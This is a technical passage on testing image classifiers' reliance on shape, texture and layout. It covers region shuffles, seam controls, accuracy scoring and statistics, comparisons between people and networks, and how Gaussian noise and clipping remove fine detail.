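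The images were 320 pixels wide and came from Imagenette's ten classes. The last column gives a ResNet-50's lowest accuracy across the settings for each transformation. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 86.2%.

| Transformation | What it does | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid shuffle | moves whole blocks, 20 to 160 pixels wide | 85.0% |
| Within-grid shuffle | mixes the pixels inside each block | 53.9% |
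| Local structure shuffle | mixes the pixels inside each block and moves the blocks | 51.4% |
| Full random shuffle | mixes pixels across the whole picture | 47.5% |
| Segmentation within shuffle | mixes the pixels inside each superpixel | 51.9% |
| Segmentation displacement shuffle | mixes the pixels of each superpixel and moves them into another | 43.0% |
| Colour flatten | lays out each colour channel as one long row of pixels | 75.7% |

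Only the grid shuffle is a region swap in the sense that it leaves the pixels inside each region unchanged. The others also remove texture and local shape. If the full random shuffle moves every pixel, it leaves little of the picture except its colours, though Malik and colleagues describe it as altering only global structure.

The segmentation displacement shuffle tests layout by swapping whole regions, called superpixels, so it doesn't cut the picture along arbitrary straight lines. But it also changes the proportions of the colours, because superpixels differ in size. When a small superpixel replaces a large one, the procedure repeats some of its pixels to fill the space, and when a large one replaces a small one, it drops the surplus. The change in colour proportions may be why accuracy was even lower than after the full random shuffle, which keeps every pixel.

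Malik and colleagues trained a separate network on each transformation, so these figures have the same limit as the other retraining experiments. ResNet-50 lost about one point with 20-pixel blocks, which means those blocks were enough to tell ten rather different classes apart.

The blocks' width matters as well as their number. An earlier version of the work, *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (2022), used the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-100. On these, ResNet-50 got 47.8% right with unaltered pictures, 44.9% with 16-pixel blocks and 29.4% with 4-pixel blocks. The 4-pixel grid had only 64 blocks, compared with 256 for the 20-pixel blocks in the larger pictures, yet it lowered accuracy much more. Part of the difference may come from CIFAR-100 having 100 classes instead of ten, but a block 4 pixels wide can hardly contain a feature.

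### A quadrant swap on handwritten digits

Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, used a quadrant swap to compare a standard convolutional network with what they call a free convolutional network. The free network had the same layers but learned a separate set of filters for each position instead of sharing one set across all positions. The researchers expected the standard network to rely mainly on which features a picture contains, and the free network to learn how features are arranged.

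Ott and colleagues trained the standard network and the free network on MNIST, and both classified about 99% of normal test digits correctly. They then swapped quadrants I (top right) and III (bottom left) of the test digits. The standard network still got nearly 50% right. The free network did "nearly 20% worse", which means an accuracy of about 30% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 40% if it is relative. They conclude that the standard network relies less on global structure than the free network does.

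This is plausible as a comparison of the two networks, but the standard network also lost half its accuracy, even though two of the four quadrants had not moved. A handwritten digit is a plain stroke on a plain background and has almost no texture. For the digits it still classified correctly, the standard network probably used local shape, such as a loop or a corner, or the two quadrants that had stayed in place. The size of the drop suggests that this network depended heavily on where the strokes were, and the result does not support the idea that convolutional networks recognise things by texture.

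That dependence could be on arrangement or on position, and another experiment by Ott and colleagues suggests that position was important. They shifted whole digits by up to a quarter of the picture's width and height. This mostly preserves the digit's shape, although a large shift can push part of a stroke out of the picture. Accuracy fell to 36.7% for the standard network and 37.2% for the free network, so shifting the digit lowered the standard network's accuracy more than swapping two quadrants did.

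The networks' design helps explain this. ResNet-50 averages its final maps, but both of Ott and colleagues' networks pass theirs to a layer of 1,024 units with a separate weight for every position. By the formula given earlier, the receptive field of the last convolutional layer is 15 pixels wide, while the digits are 28 pixels wide. Only the position-dependent layers after it can therefore combine information from the whole digit.

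The gap between the networks has another possible explanation. The free network's filters at the bottom left were trained only on strokes that occur there. After the swap they receive strokes from the top right, and they may miss features that the standard network's shared filters would detect anywhere. The free network would then do worse because it no longer recognises the parts, not because it relies more on their arrangement. The two networks did equally badly in the shift experiment, which gives this explanation little support but doesn't rule it out.

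Networks trained on shifted digits would be better subjects for a swap test, because a large drop in accuracy after a swap would be harder to attribute to the change in position. Training with shifts of up to 20% raised accuracy on shifted digits to 98.6% for the standard network and 97.7% for the free one.

Ott and colleagues also used Gaussian noise, but they added it to the training pictures, so their results measure the effect of training on noise rather than how well a trained network classifies noisy pictures. A standard network trained with the strongest noise still got 98.2% of clean digits right. On CIFAR-10, the same training reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 67.1% to 38.3%.

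### Measuring the effect of the seams

Burgert and colleagues built a control for the artificial edges that a patch shuffle creates. They shuffled a picture, copied a strip two pixels wide along every cut, one pixel from each side, and pasted these strips onto the unshuffled original. This produced the normal picture with a grid of thin lines across it. The table gives relative accuracy for three networks with the lines alone and with the full shuffle. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with much heavier augmentation.

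| Network | 2×2: lines / shuffle | 4×4: lines / shuffle | 8×8: lines / shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.950 / 0.921 | 0.809 / 0.548 | 0.540 / 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.983 / 0.980 | 0.870 / 0.837 | 0.554 / 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.991 / 0.983 | 0.957 / 0.859 | 0.911 / 0.347 |

With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost almost half its accuracy from the lines alone, even though every part of the object was still in place. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, lost only 9% with the lines and 65% with the shuffle. Without the control, a tester would have attributed each network's entire drop under shuffling to the rearrangement. Burgert and colleagues conclude that block artefacts alone don't explain the effect of shuffling. The figures support this, but for the standard ResNet-50 the loss from the lines was about half as large as the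 loss from shuffling.

The quadrant results show why a swap needs a control even when the drop is small. The shuffle lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.029 more than the lines did, and the modern one's by 0.003 more. If the control used the same 800 pictures as the main experiment, 0.003 is about two pictures.

Training on images with a few long seams evidently doesn't protect a network from a fine grid of them. The modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 were both trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and so produces straight artificial edges. But on the 8×8 grid, the modern ResNet-50 was hardly better with lines than the standard one, whose training included only cropping and flipping.

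The control matches the shuffle only approximately. The lines on an 8×8 grid cover about 12% of a 224-pixel picture, whereas shuffling deletes no pixels. Burgert and colleagues note that the lines also interrupt contours slightly, so the control damages shape a little. But a shuffle separates the two halves of an eye that lies on a cut, while a thin line leaves them next to each other. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects the loss of both layout and some local features, and an 8×8 grid cuts through many such features.

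Sliding the image gives a closer control for a quadrant swap. Moving it 16 pixels sideways and 16 pixels down, with the edges wrapping round, creates the same seams as the full swap, because in both cases the old left edge meets the old right edge and the old top meets the old bottom. After the small slide, the seams are near the border, and an object that keeps clear of the wrapped edges stays in one piece. If accuracy falls much further after the full swap than after the small slide, the seams don't explain the extra drop, which comes from cutting the object into four and losing its layout.

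To separate those two, the tester can cut the object in both versions and rearrange it in only one. The tester trims each quadrant from 112 to 88 pixels a side and surrounds it with grey bands 16 pixels wide, so the picture stays 224 pixels wide (16 + 88 + 16 + 88 + 16). One version keeps the quadrants in order and the other exchanges them, but both have the same bands, cuts and missing pixels. BagNet-17 would give exactly the same scores to both, because no 17-pixel window can touch two quadrants and each quadrant moves by 104 pixels, or 13 of BagNet-17's steps. The bands look as unnatural as seams and cover 38% of the picture, so accuracy may be low in both versions. The comparison only works if accuracy on the ordered version is still well above chance.

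A difference between the two versions then has to come from the arrangement of the quadrants or from their positions in the frame. To check for an effect of position, the tester can move the whole object without cutting it and measure accuracy, as Ott and colleagues did with their digits.

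## How much accuracy survives when regions are rearranged

Suppose a network labels 800 photographs, then labels them again after a tester has rearranged the regions within each one. The tester can score the two sets of labels in several ways, and the choice of score can determine which of two networks appears to depend more on layout.

### Scoring the answers

The table compares two convolutional networks that Burgert and colleagues tested on photographs shuffled in a 3×3 grid. The accuracy on shuffled photographs is the original accuracy multiplied by the relative accuracy.

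| Network | Originals | Shuffled | Relative accuracy | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 79.4% | 0.832 | 0.820 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 74.5% | 0.870 | 0.860 |

ResNet-50 classified more of the shuffled photographs correctly, but EfficientNet kept a larger share of its original accuracy. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for damaged pictures. The share of accuracy kept is a better measure of reliance on layout, because the mistakes EfficientNet makes on intact photographs have nothing to do with shuffling.

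The last column corrects for guessing, so that chance is 0 and the original accuracy is 1:

rescaled accuracy = (A_shuffled − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

There are 16 classes here, so chance is 1/16 and the correction is small. The correction matters more when there are few classes or the network is weak. Suppose two networks sort pictures into ten classes. The accuracy of one falls from 95% to 50%, and that of the other from 60% to 32%. The weaker network has the higher relative accuracy (0.533 against 0.526) but the lower rescaled accuracy (0.44 against 0.47), because guessing could account for a larger share of its remaining accuracy. The formula also assumes that the classes are equally common. In an uneven set, a network that always gives the most common label can score far above 1 divided by the number of classes.

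Some testers use only pictures that the network classified correctly before the shuffle. This removes pictures that it gets right only after the shuffle, usually by luck:

relative accuracy = share of right answers kept + (newly right answers / originally right answers)

Suppose network A gets 760 of 800 original pictures right. After the shuffle, it still gets 600 of these right, plus 8 that it originally got wrong, so its relative accuracy is 0.80. Network B gets 600 originals right, keeps 450 and gains 36, so its relative accuracy is 0.81. Counting only the pictures each network originally got right, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.75. The order changes because a weaker network has more wrong answers that a shuffle can correct by chance. However, this second measure tests the networks on different sets of pictures. Using only pictures that both originally got right solves this problem but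 leaves mostly easy ones.

Measured accuracy also depends on the rule for counting an answer as correct. Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within a category, such as every breed of dog, and accepted the answer only if the total exceeded 0.5. When they accepted the top answer regardless of its probability, the standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy on a 6×6 shuffle rose from 0.276 to 0.361, and ConvNeXtV2's lead over a ResNet-50 with modern training grew from 0.029 to 0.083. The ranking of the cues stayed the same, but scores computed with a threshold reflect a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

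### How much 800 photographs can show

If a network classifies a fraction p of n photographs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For ResNet-50's 79.4% on 800 shuffled photographs, this is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.6% to 82.2%, or about 2.8 points either way. Dividing these limits by the original accuracy gives a relative accuracy between about 0.80 and 0.86. Each category has only 50 photographs, so at 80% accuracy its interval is 11 points either way.

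Burgert and colleagues report a narrower interval of ±0.010 for the same score. Their significance tests used four values per group, so this interval appears to measure the spread among those values rather than the uncertainty from the choice of these 800 photographs.

When two networks label the same photographs, their accuracy should be compared with a paired test, which counts only the photographs that one network got right and the other got wrong. In the table, ResNet-50 got about 39 more shuffled photographs right than EfficientNet. If only ResNet-50 was right on 89 photographs and only EfficientNet was right on 50, the difference would be 4.9 points, with an interval of 2.9 points either way. Treating the two results as separate samples would widen the interval to 4.1 points either way. The simplest way to find an interval for relative accuracy is to draw 800 photographs at random from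 the set, with repeats allowed, recalculate both networks' scores, and repeat this a few thousand times.

### People and networks on the same photographs

The photographs in this experiment came from the ImageNet validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and a range of networks on five versions of each one:

- the original
- a 3×3 shuffle, to suppress global shape
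- a 6×6 shuffle, to suppress local shape
- a bilateral filter, to suppress texture
- greyscale, to remove colour

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those with similar colours. This smooths fur or grass but mostly preserves the strong edge between an animal and its background.

Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled photograph by remembering the original. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing. Participants then chose from 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". The researchers used names instead of icons because the silhouettes in an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues may have biased people towards using shape.

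The first column of the table gives accuracy on the originals, and the others give relative accuracy.

| | Originals | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.931 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| EfficientNet | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
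| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a sixth of its accuracy under the 3×3 shuffle, slightly less than it lost under the bilateral filter, and almost three quarters under the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

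People also did well on the 3×3 shuffle, losing less than 4% of their accuracy. They can recognise a dog from its outline, but its face or paw was usually enough when the outline was in pieces. A network that keeps 94% of its accuracy may likewise be able to use global shape without needing it for these photographs.

On the 6×6 shuffle, the ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe scored 0.618 and the other ResNet-50 scored 0.276, a difference that must come from training. The modern recipe ran for 600 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 100, and its heavier augmentation may have trained the network on cut-up pictures. But a newer recipe isn't always enough for a high score, since EfficientNet scored 0.240 even with 300 million additional training pictures.

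ViT scored about the same as the modern ResNet-50 on every altered version, so transformers don't form a separate group either. CLIP came closest to people, and Burgert and colleagues suggest this may be because it learned from text. That is plausible, but CLIP also trained on far more pictures than most of the other networks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Similar averages don't show that CLIP and people succeed on the same photographs or use the same cues.

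### How fine a shuffle people can tolerate

Malik and colleagues also tested people on shuffled pictures, with no time limit and ten categories instead of 16. Their 32 participants got all the unaltered pictures right, so accuracy and relative accuracy are the same in that study. The table orders both sets of results by grid size.

| Grid | People's relative accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.00 | Malik and colleagues |
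| 3×3 | 0.965 | Burgert and colleagues |
| 4×4 | 1.00 | Malik and colleagues |
| 6×6 | 0.763 | Burgert and colleagues |
| 8×8 | 0.53 | Malik and colleagues |
| 16×16 | 0.33 | Malik and colleagues |

The two experiments are consistent with each other. Losing the layout hardly affects people while the pieces are large enough to contain recognisable parts, but they begin to fail when the cuts go through those parts. A network that fails on an 8×8 shuffle is therefore not necessarily processing the image in an unusual way.

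The exact percentages from Malik and colleagues are much less certain than 32 participants might suggest, because everyone saw the same three pictures for each setting. More participants make it clearer how hard those three pictures are, but not how hard other pictures would be. In another of their tests, which mixed about half the pixels inside each block, people got 87% right with 20-pixel blocks, 100% with 40-pixel, 47% with 80-pixel and 99% with 160-pixel. There is no obvious reason for 80-pixel blocks to be so hard, so the dip probably comes from the choice of pictures.

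The problem is worse for the networks because they give only one answer per picture. ResNet-50 got two of the three unaltered pictures right, or 67%, although its accuracy on the full test set was 86.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval for two right answers out of three extends from 9% to 99%.

On the full test set, ResNet-50 lost only about one point with the 16×16 shuffle, but Malik and colleagues had trained it on 9,469 pictures shuffled in the same way, while people had 11 practice pictures. The result therefore doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs would beat people on shuffled ones.

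### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

How much a classifier relies on global shape also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and remote-sensing (aerial or satellite) images. They used the rescaled score because the datasets had different numbers of classes.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while filtering or greyscale reduced it only slightly. Greyscale reduced accuracy substantially on most of the medical sets, where colour helps identify stained tissue and skin lesions, for example. It made no difference on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Remote sensing networks also lost accuracy in greyscale, and they relied most on texture. Many of their classes, such as farmland or housing, are areas of repeated detail with no characteristic outline.

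Pretraining can change these results. Remote sensing networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 7% more accuracy under shuffling than those trained from scratch, but up to 20% less under filtering or greyscale. Results from ordinary photographs therefore may not apply to a network for satellite images, even one with the same architecture.

The medical averages also include some weak networks. The retina network classified 57.5% of images correctly, and chance is 20% because there are five classes. Its original accuracy is only 37.5 points above chance, so a change of one percentage point moves its rescaled score by almost 0.03. The skin lesion network got 79% of all images right, but its average accuracy across classes was only 54%, which suggests that it did much better on common classes than on rare ones. One divided by the number of classes is a poor estimate of the accuracy that network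 could reach without using the image.

### Local shape or texture

The conclusion that these networks rely on local shape and not texture depends on comparing a shuffle with a filter, but the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6×6 shuffle left 0.176 of the shape score, while a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings as in the main experiment left 0.521 of the texture score. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore probably look more dependent on shape.

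Stronger filters would remove more texture but also damage the outline. A box blur, which gives every neighbouring pixel equal weight, reduced the texture score to 0.193 but also cut the shape score to 0.363. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter because it offered the best compromise, and they acknowledge that some texture survives it.

The 6×6 shuffle, too, disrupts more than local shape. It leaves about a third of 17-pixel windows intact but only 2% of 33-pixel windows, by the formula in the previous section. It therefore cuts up textures that a network recognises from an area 33 pixels wide, such as a few broad stripes, along with the ears and paws. The shuffle also adds seams, and the grid-line control suggests that seams alone account for part of the standard ResNet-50's loss of accuracy.

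*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to equalise the doses by measuring how much each alteration blurs the distinction between categories. It represents every picture by a fixed set of measurements of contrast at different scales and positions, which do not come from the networks under test. It then uses the original pictures to find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. In that space, J is the spread between category averages divided by the spread within categories. The dose of an alteration, which the paper calls the Semantic Degradation Index, is

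SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. The paper compares Gaussian blur with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The paper concludes that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier result.

This is a serious objection, but the new comparison also has problems. It adjusts the doses but also replaces the shuffle, so the reversal may come partly from the change of method. Warping avoids seams, but a warped dog still has its head next to its neck, and a network that relies on that arrangement may still detect it. Blur removes fine edges as well as texture. In the paper's pilot test, blur cut the two shape measures by about a third on average, while warping cut the two texture measures by about a fifth.

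The dose scale is also uncertain because the paper uses the same 800 pictures to find the combinations of up to 512 dimensions that separate the categories and then to measure that separation. With so many dimensions and so few pictures, some of the original separation is probably accidental, and almost any alteration could destroy that part. Other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but a check on new pictures would be more convincing.

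Burgert and colleagues' choice of photographs could also make both the 3×3 shuffle and the filter look less harmful than they would on a random selection. They took the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. The top label presumably scored far above the others on these photographs, so mild damage would rarely change it.

In their class-by-class test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 0.24 after the 6×6 shuffle and 0.62 after the filter, compared with 0.276 and 0.795 for the standard ResNet-50 on the selected photographs. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than filtering in 88% of classes, so the ranking does not depend on the selected photographs. But the loss from filtering almost doubled, from about 20% to 38%. Part of that increase may come from having to distinguish similar classes,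 such as breeds of dog, instead of 16 broad categories. Even so, the loss from filtering out texture in the main experiment seems too small to apply to ImageNet as a whole.

The network relied unusually little on local shape for corn, spider's webs, stone walls and zebras, which makes sense because they all have distinctive repeated patterns. It relied unusually heavily on texture for bath towels, stingrays and Chesapeake Bay retrievers.

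The joint-suppression experiment, in which classifiers were most accurate when only shape remained, does less to address the problem that features are suppressed by unequal amounts. To leave "only shape", Burgert and colleagues applied the bilateral filter and greyscale, which could still leave about half of the measured texture. To leave "only texture", they shuffled regions within the pictures and removed the colour, which left much less of the measured shape.

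A better reply comes from a repeat of the tests in which Burgert and colleagues replaced shuffling with patch rotation and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. At the settings they measured, rotation left 0.293 of the shape score and blur left 0.349 of the texture score. These fractions are much closer to each other than those for the original pair. The results across the 15 datasets were mostly similar to the original ones. The two scores measure different things, so equal fractions don't guarantee equal damage, but the repeat makes it less likely that a weak filter explains the whole result.

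The evidence that image classifiers rely on global shape only to a limited extent is stronger than the evidence that they rely more on local shape than on texture. A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3×3 shuffle. The shuffle also added seams and cut through parts, so losing the layout alone probably reduced its accuracy by less than 17% of the original level on those photographs. Whether the remaining accuracy is attributed mostly to local shape or to texture depends on how much of each the tester removes, and researchers haven't agreed on a common scale for measuring that.

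### Networks designed to use less texture

If shuffling measures reliance on layout, a network that has learned to depend less on texture should lose more accuracy when its input is shuffled. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Defective Convolutional Networks* by switching off about 90% of the units in selected early layers. They chose the units at random before training and kept them at zero during both training and testing, whereas dropout switches off different units at each training step and restores them all for testing. They expected the permanent gaps to disrupt fine texture more than large contours.

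Each defective network was compared with a standard one, using only ImageNet pictures that both had classified correctly. The last column gives accuracy on pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks. Repainting distorts texture but preserves the objects' overall shapes.

| Network | 2×2 shuffle | 4×4 shuffle | 8×8 shuffle | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 99.8% | 87.3% | 18.0% | 15.1% |
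| ResNet-50, defective | 98.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% | 21.2% |
| DenseNet-121, standard | 99.6% | 85.9% | 18.8% | 15.5% |
| DenseNet-121, defective | 92.2% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 19.1% |
| VGG-19, standard | 99.1% | 81.6% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| VGG-19, defective | 98.0% | 71.9% | 11.0% | 14.0% |

The defective networks did worse on every shuffling test and better on every set of repainted pictures. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a shift from relying on texture to relying on shape. The two results together are more convincing than the shuffling results alone, because a network that was generally worse at handling altered pictures should have done worse on the repainted ones too.

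The shuffle results might also reflect a difference in margins, since choosing pictures that both networks got right only matches their starting accuracy. If the defective network was only just right on many of these pictures, a smaller change in its scores would have been enough to cause a mistake. Comparing pictures on which the two networks had similar margins would help to test this.

These figures also show why scores from different experiments are hard to combine. The standard ResNet-50 scored 87.3% on a 4×4 shuffle here, while the one Burgert and colleagues tested had a relative accuracy of only 0.548 on the same grid. That gap is larger than the difference between a standard and a defective network. The second experiment used 16 broad categories, which should have made it easier, but it also required more than 50% confidence, used different photographs and did not exclude pictures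 that a comparison network had misclassified. The two copies of ResNet-50 were also trained differently. None of these differences makes either figure wrong.

### Networks that learn from event cameras

A more recent attempt to reduce reliance on texture uses event cameras, whose pixels record only changes in brightness. A moving object's edges produce many such changes, while plain surfaces produce few. Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary ImageNet photographs to give the right labels and to match the probabilities of a second network, which had been trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. Training one network to match another's probabilities is called distillation.

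They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-34 trained for the same number of epochs. The figures in brackets are relative accuracies.

| Network | Originals | 4×4 shuffle | 4×4 rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-34 | 75.9% | 53.8% (0.71) | 46.5% (0.61) |
| Event-distilled ResNet-34 | 70.8% | 37.5% (0.53) | 31.6% (0.45) |

The event-distilled network was 5 points behind before the shuffle and 16 points behind after it. With 50,000 validation pictures, the sampling error for each score is less than half a point, which is too small to explain the gap. Four other architectures, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, also showed steeper losses as the grid became finer.

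Kihara and colleagues conclude that event distillation makes a network depend more on large shapes that span patches. Loss of colour doesn't seem to explain the effect, because networks distilled from teachers that had seen only greyscale or black-and-white pictures lost accuracy less steeply. But a network that has learned to respond to edges might also be unusually sensitive to the artificial edges at seams. The event-distilled network also kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary one under heavy pixelation, which produces square blocks with sharp borders. Both explanations predict that result, since pixelation also breaks up real contours. Pasting only the grid lines onto intact pictures would help to distinguish the two explanations.

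The same study found that a network can have a higher shape bias without being more sensitive to shuffling. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, the ordinary ResNet-34 had a shape bias of 0.21. Event distillation raised this to 0.38, and training on repainted pictures raised it to 0.43. Yet the network trained on repainted pictures lost about as much accuracy under shuffling as the ordinary one. It may have learned to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict, while still being able to use texture when shuffling breaks up the shape.

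## Adding Gaussian noise: how strong, what it removes and how accuracy falls

Heavy noise leaves only the coarse content of a picture, so a network that stays accurate under it must be relying on coarse features. These could be global shape, but they could also be colour.

### Adding the noise

Take a pixel value x on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The tester draws a random number n from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

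y = min(1, max(0, x + σn))

Each colour channel of each pixel gets its own n. The min and max clip the result to between 0 and 1, because an image file can't store values outside that range.

The number σ means nothing without its scale. The three rows below describe the same noise, the strongest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C benchmark.

| Scale of the pixel values | σ |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.38 |
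| 0 to 255 | 97 |
| Normalised for a typical ImageNet network | about 1.7 |

Normalised inputs cause the most trouble. Before a picture enters the network, the code usually subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. The division multiplies any noise already in the picture by about 4.4. Noise of σ = 0.38 added after this step is equivalent to only 0.086 on the original scale, so the network will look far more robust than it is. Clipping to 0–1 after normalisation is worse, because normalised values run from about −2.1 to 2.6 and much of the picture would disappear.

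Software libraries also have different conventions. The noise function in PyTorch's image library takes a standard deviation (0.1 by default) and clips the result unless the user turns clipping off. Without clipping, whole-number pixels can overflow. For example, adding 20 to 250 gives 270, which wraps round to 14, so a nearly white pixel turns nearly black. By default, Albumentations' *GaussNoise* draws σ at random between 0.2 and 0.44 of the maximum value and leaves half the pictures clean, which makes sense for training but not for a test.

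By default, Albumentations also adds the same noise to all three colour channels. This changes a pixel's brightness more than independent noise with the same σ, which partly cancels when the channels are averaged, leaving a standard deviation of 0.58σ. Researchers sometimes report the variance, σ², instead of σ, and a variance of 0.5 is a standard deviation of 0.71.

Noise, like a region swap, should be applied after resizing and cropping, because shrinking a noisy picture from 448 to 224 pixels by averaging 2×2 blocks would halve σ. Compressing the noisy picture as a JPEG would also remove some of the noise.

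### Clipping lowers the contrast

Noise can make a black pixel brighter but not darker. Half of the noise values are negative, and clipping sets those pixels back to 0. The other half raise the pixel's average value to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. At σ = 0.38, black averages 0.15 and, by symmetry, white averages 0.85, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 0.70. At σ = 0.71, many noise values also push black pixels above 1, where they are clipped. Black therefore averages 0.26 instead of the 0.28 given by 0.4σ, and the difference falls to 0.49.

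Clipping shrinks small differences in brightness by the share of noisy pixel values it cuts off. At σ = 0.38, that share is 19% for mid-grey pixels and about half for nearly black ones, so detail in shadows loses the most contrast. Clipping also reduces the noise in shadows to about 0.58σ, which makes up for most of the loss.

A network might still do badly because of the low contrast rather than the noise. To check, the tester can replace every pixel with the average value it would have after noise and clipping. This gives a noise-free image with the same contrast as the noisy one, so any loss of accuracy on it comes from contrast alone.

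*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) reports that clipping had little effect on the noise used in the study. The ImageNet noise was weak, with a standard deviation of at most about 11 on the 0–255 scale, so this finding does not apply to noise with σ = 97.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, avoided most clipping by converting pictures to greyscale and reducing their contrast to 30%, which put all pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −w and w. No pixels were clipped up to w = 0.35, but 17.2% were clipped at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9.

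Lowering an image's contrast makes the same noise more harmful, because the image signal becomes weaker relative to the noise. Uniform noise between −w and w has a standard deviation of w/√3, which is 0.115 at w = 0.2. Relative to an image at 30% contrast, that noise is as strong as noise with σ = 0.38 at full contrast.

### Why fine detail goes first

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies, from one light-dark cycle across the whole picture to one cycle every two pixels. The outline of a large animal depends mostly on low frequencies, and its fur mostly on high ones. The power at a frequency is the squared strength of the waves there. As *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) derives, adding noise simply adds its variance to the picture's power at every frequency f, on average and before clipping:

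P_noisy(f) = P(f) + σ²

The noise term is the same at all frequencies, but the picture's own power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly as A/f², where A depends on the picture's contrast. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (2023) measured the exponent as 2.05 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels and 2.1 for CIFAR-10. Noise and picture have equal power where A/f² = σ², so

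f* = √A / σ

At spatial frequencies above f*, the noise is stronger than the picture. If the picture's power falls as 1/f², doubling the noise's standard deviation σ halves f*. The exponent varies, and *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives a typical range of 2 to 3. With an exponent of 3, doubling σ would lower f* by only 37%.

The following figures are for a 224-pixel picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, assuming an exponent of exactly 2 and ignoring clipping. The picture's total power then determines A.

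| σ (0–1 scale) | f*, in cycles across the picture | Width of one light or dark stripe at f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 51 | 2.2 pixels |
| 0.38 | 26 | 4.4 pixels |
| 0.76 | 13 | 8.7 pixels |

A tester who wants to hide fur but keep the ears visible would choose a σ that puts f* between their spatial frequencies. But the law describes averages over many pictures. A close-up of a zebra has extra power at the frequency of its stripes, so the stripes remain visible in stronger noise than the table implies.

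### What averaging can recover

Detail above f* isn't necessarily lost, because averaging neighbouring pixels partly cancels their independent noise. At σ = 0.38, the average of the 64 noise values in an 8×8 block has a standard deviation of 0.38/√64, or about 0.048.

Suppose an animal is 0.2 brighter than its background. Comparing one pixel from each side of the outline identifies the brighter side only 65% of the time, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.54. Comparing an 8×8 block from each side reduces that to 0.067, and the answer is right 99.9% of the time. In general, for two blocks w pixels wide whose true brightness differs by d, the ratio of difference to noise is

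d · w / (σ√2)

The table applies this formula to four details at σ = 0.38, with invented but plausible widths and contrasts.

| Detail | Block width w | Difference d | Ratio | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairs in a brown coat | 2 pixels | 0.1 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Edge of an ear | 4 pixels | 0.2 | 1.5 | 93% |
| Outline of the body | 8 pixels | 0.2 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| A zebra's stripes | 4 pixels | 0.6 | 4.5 | over 99.9% |

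When a zebra fills the frame, its stripes are easier to detect through noise than its outline, even though they are texture. Noise hides detail that is both fine and faint, and these stripes are wide and high in contrast. Testers should check the width and contrast of the textures in their own pictures before saying that a noise level removes texture.

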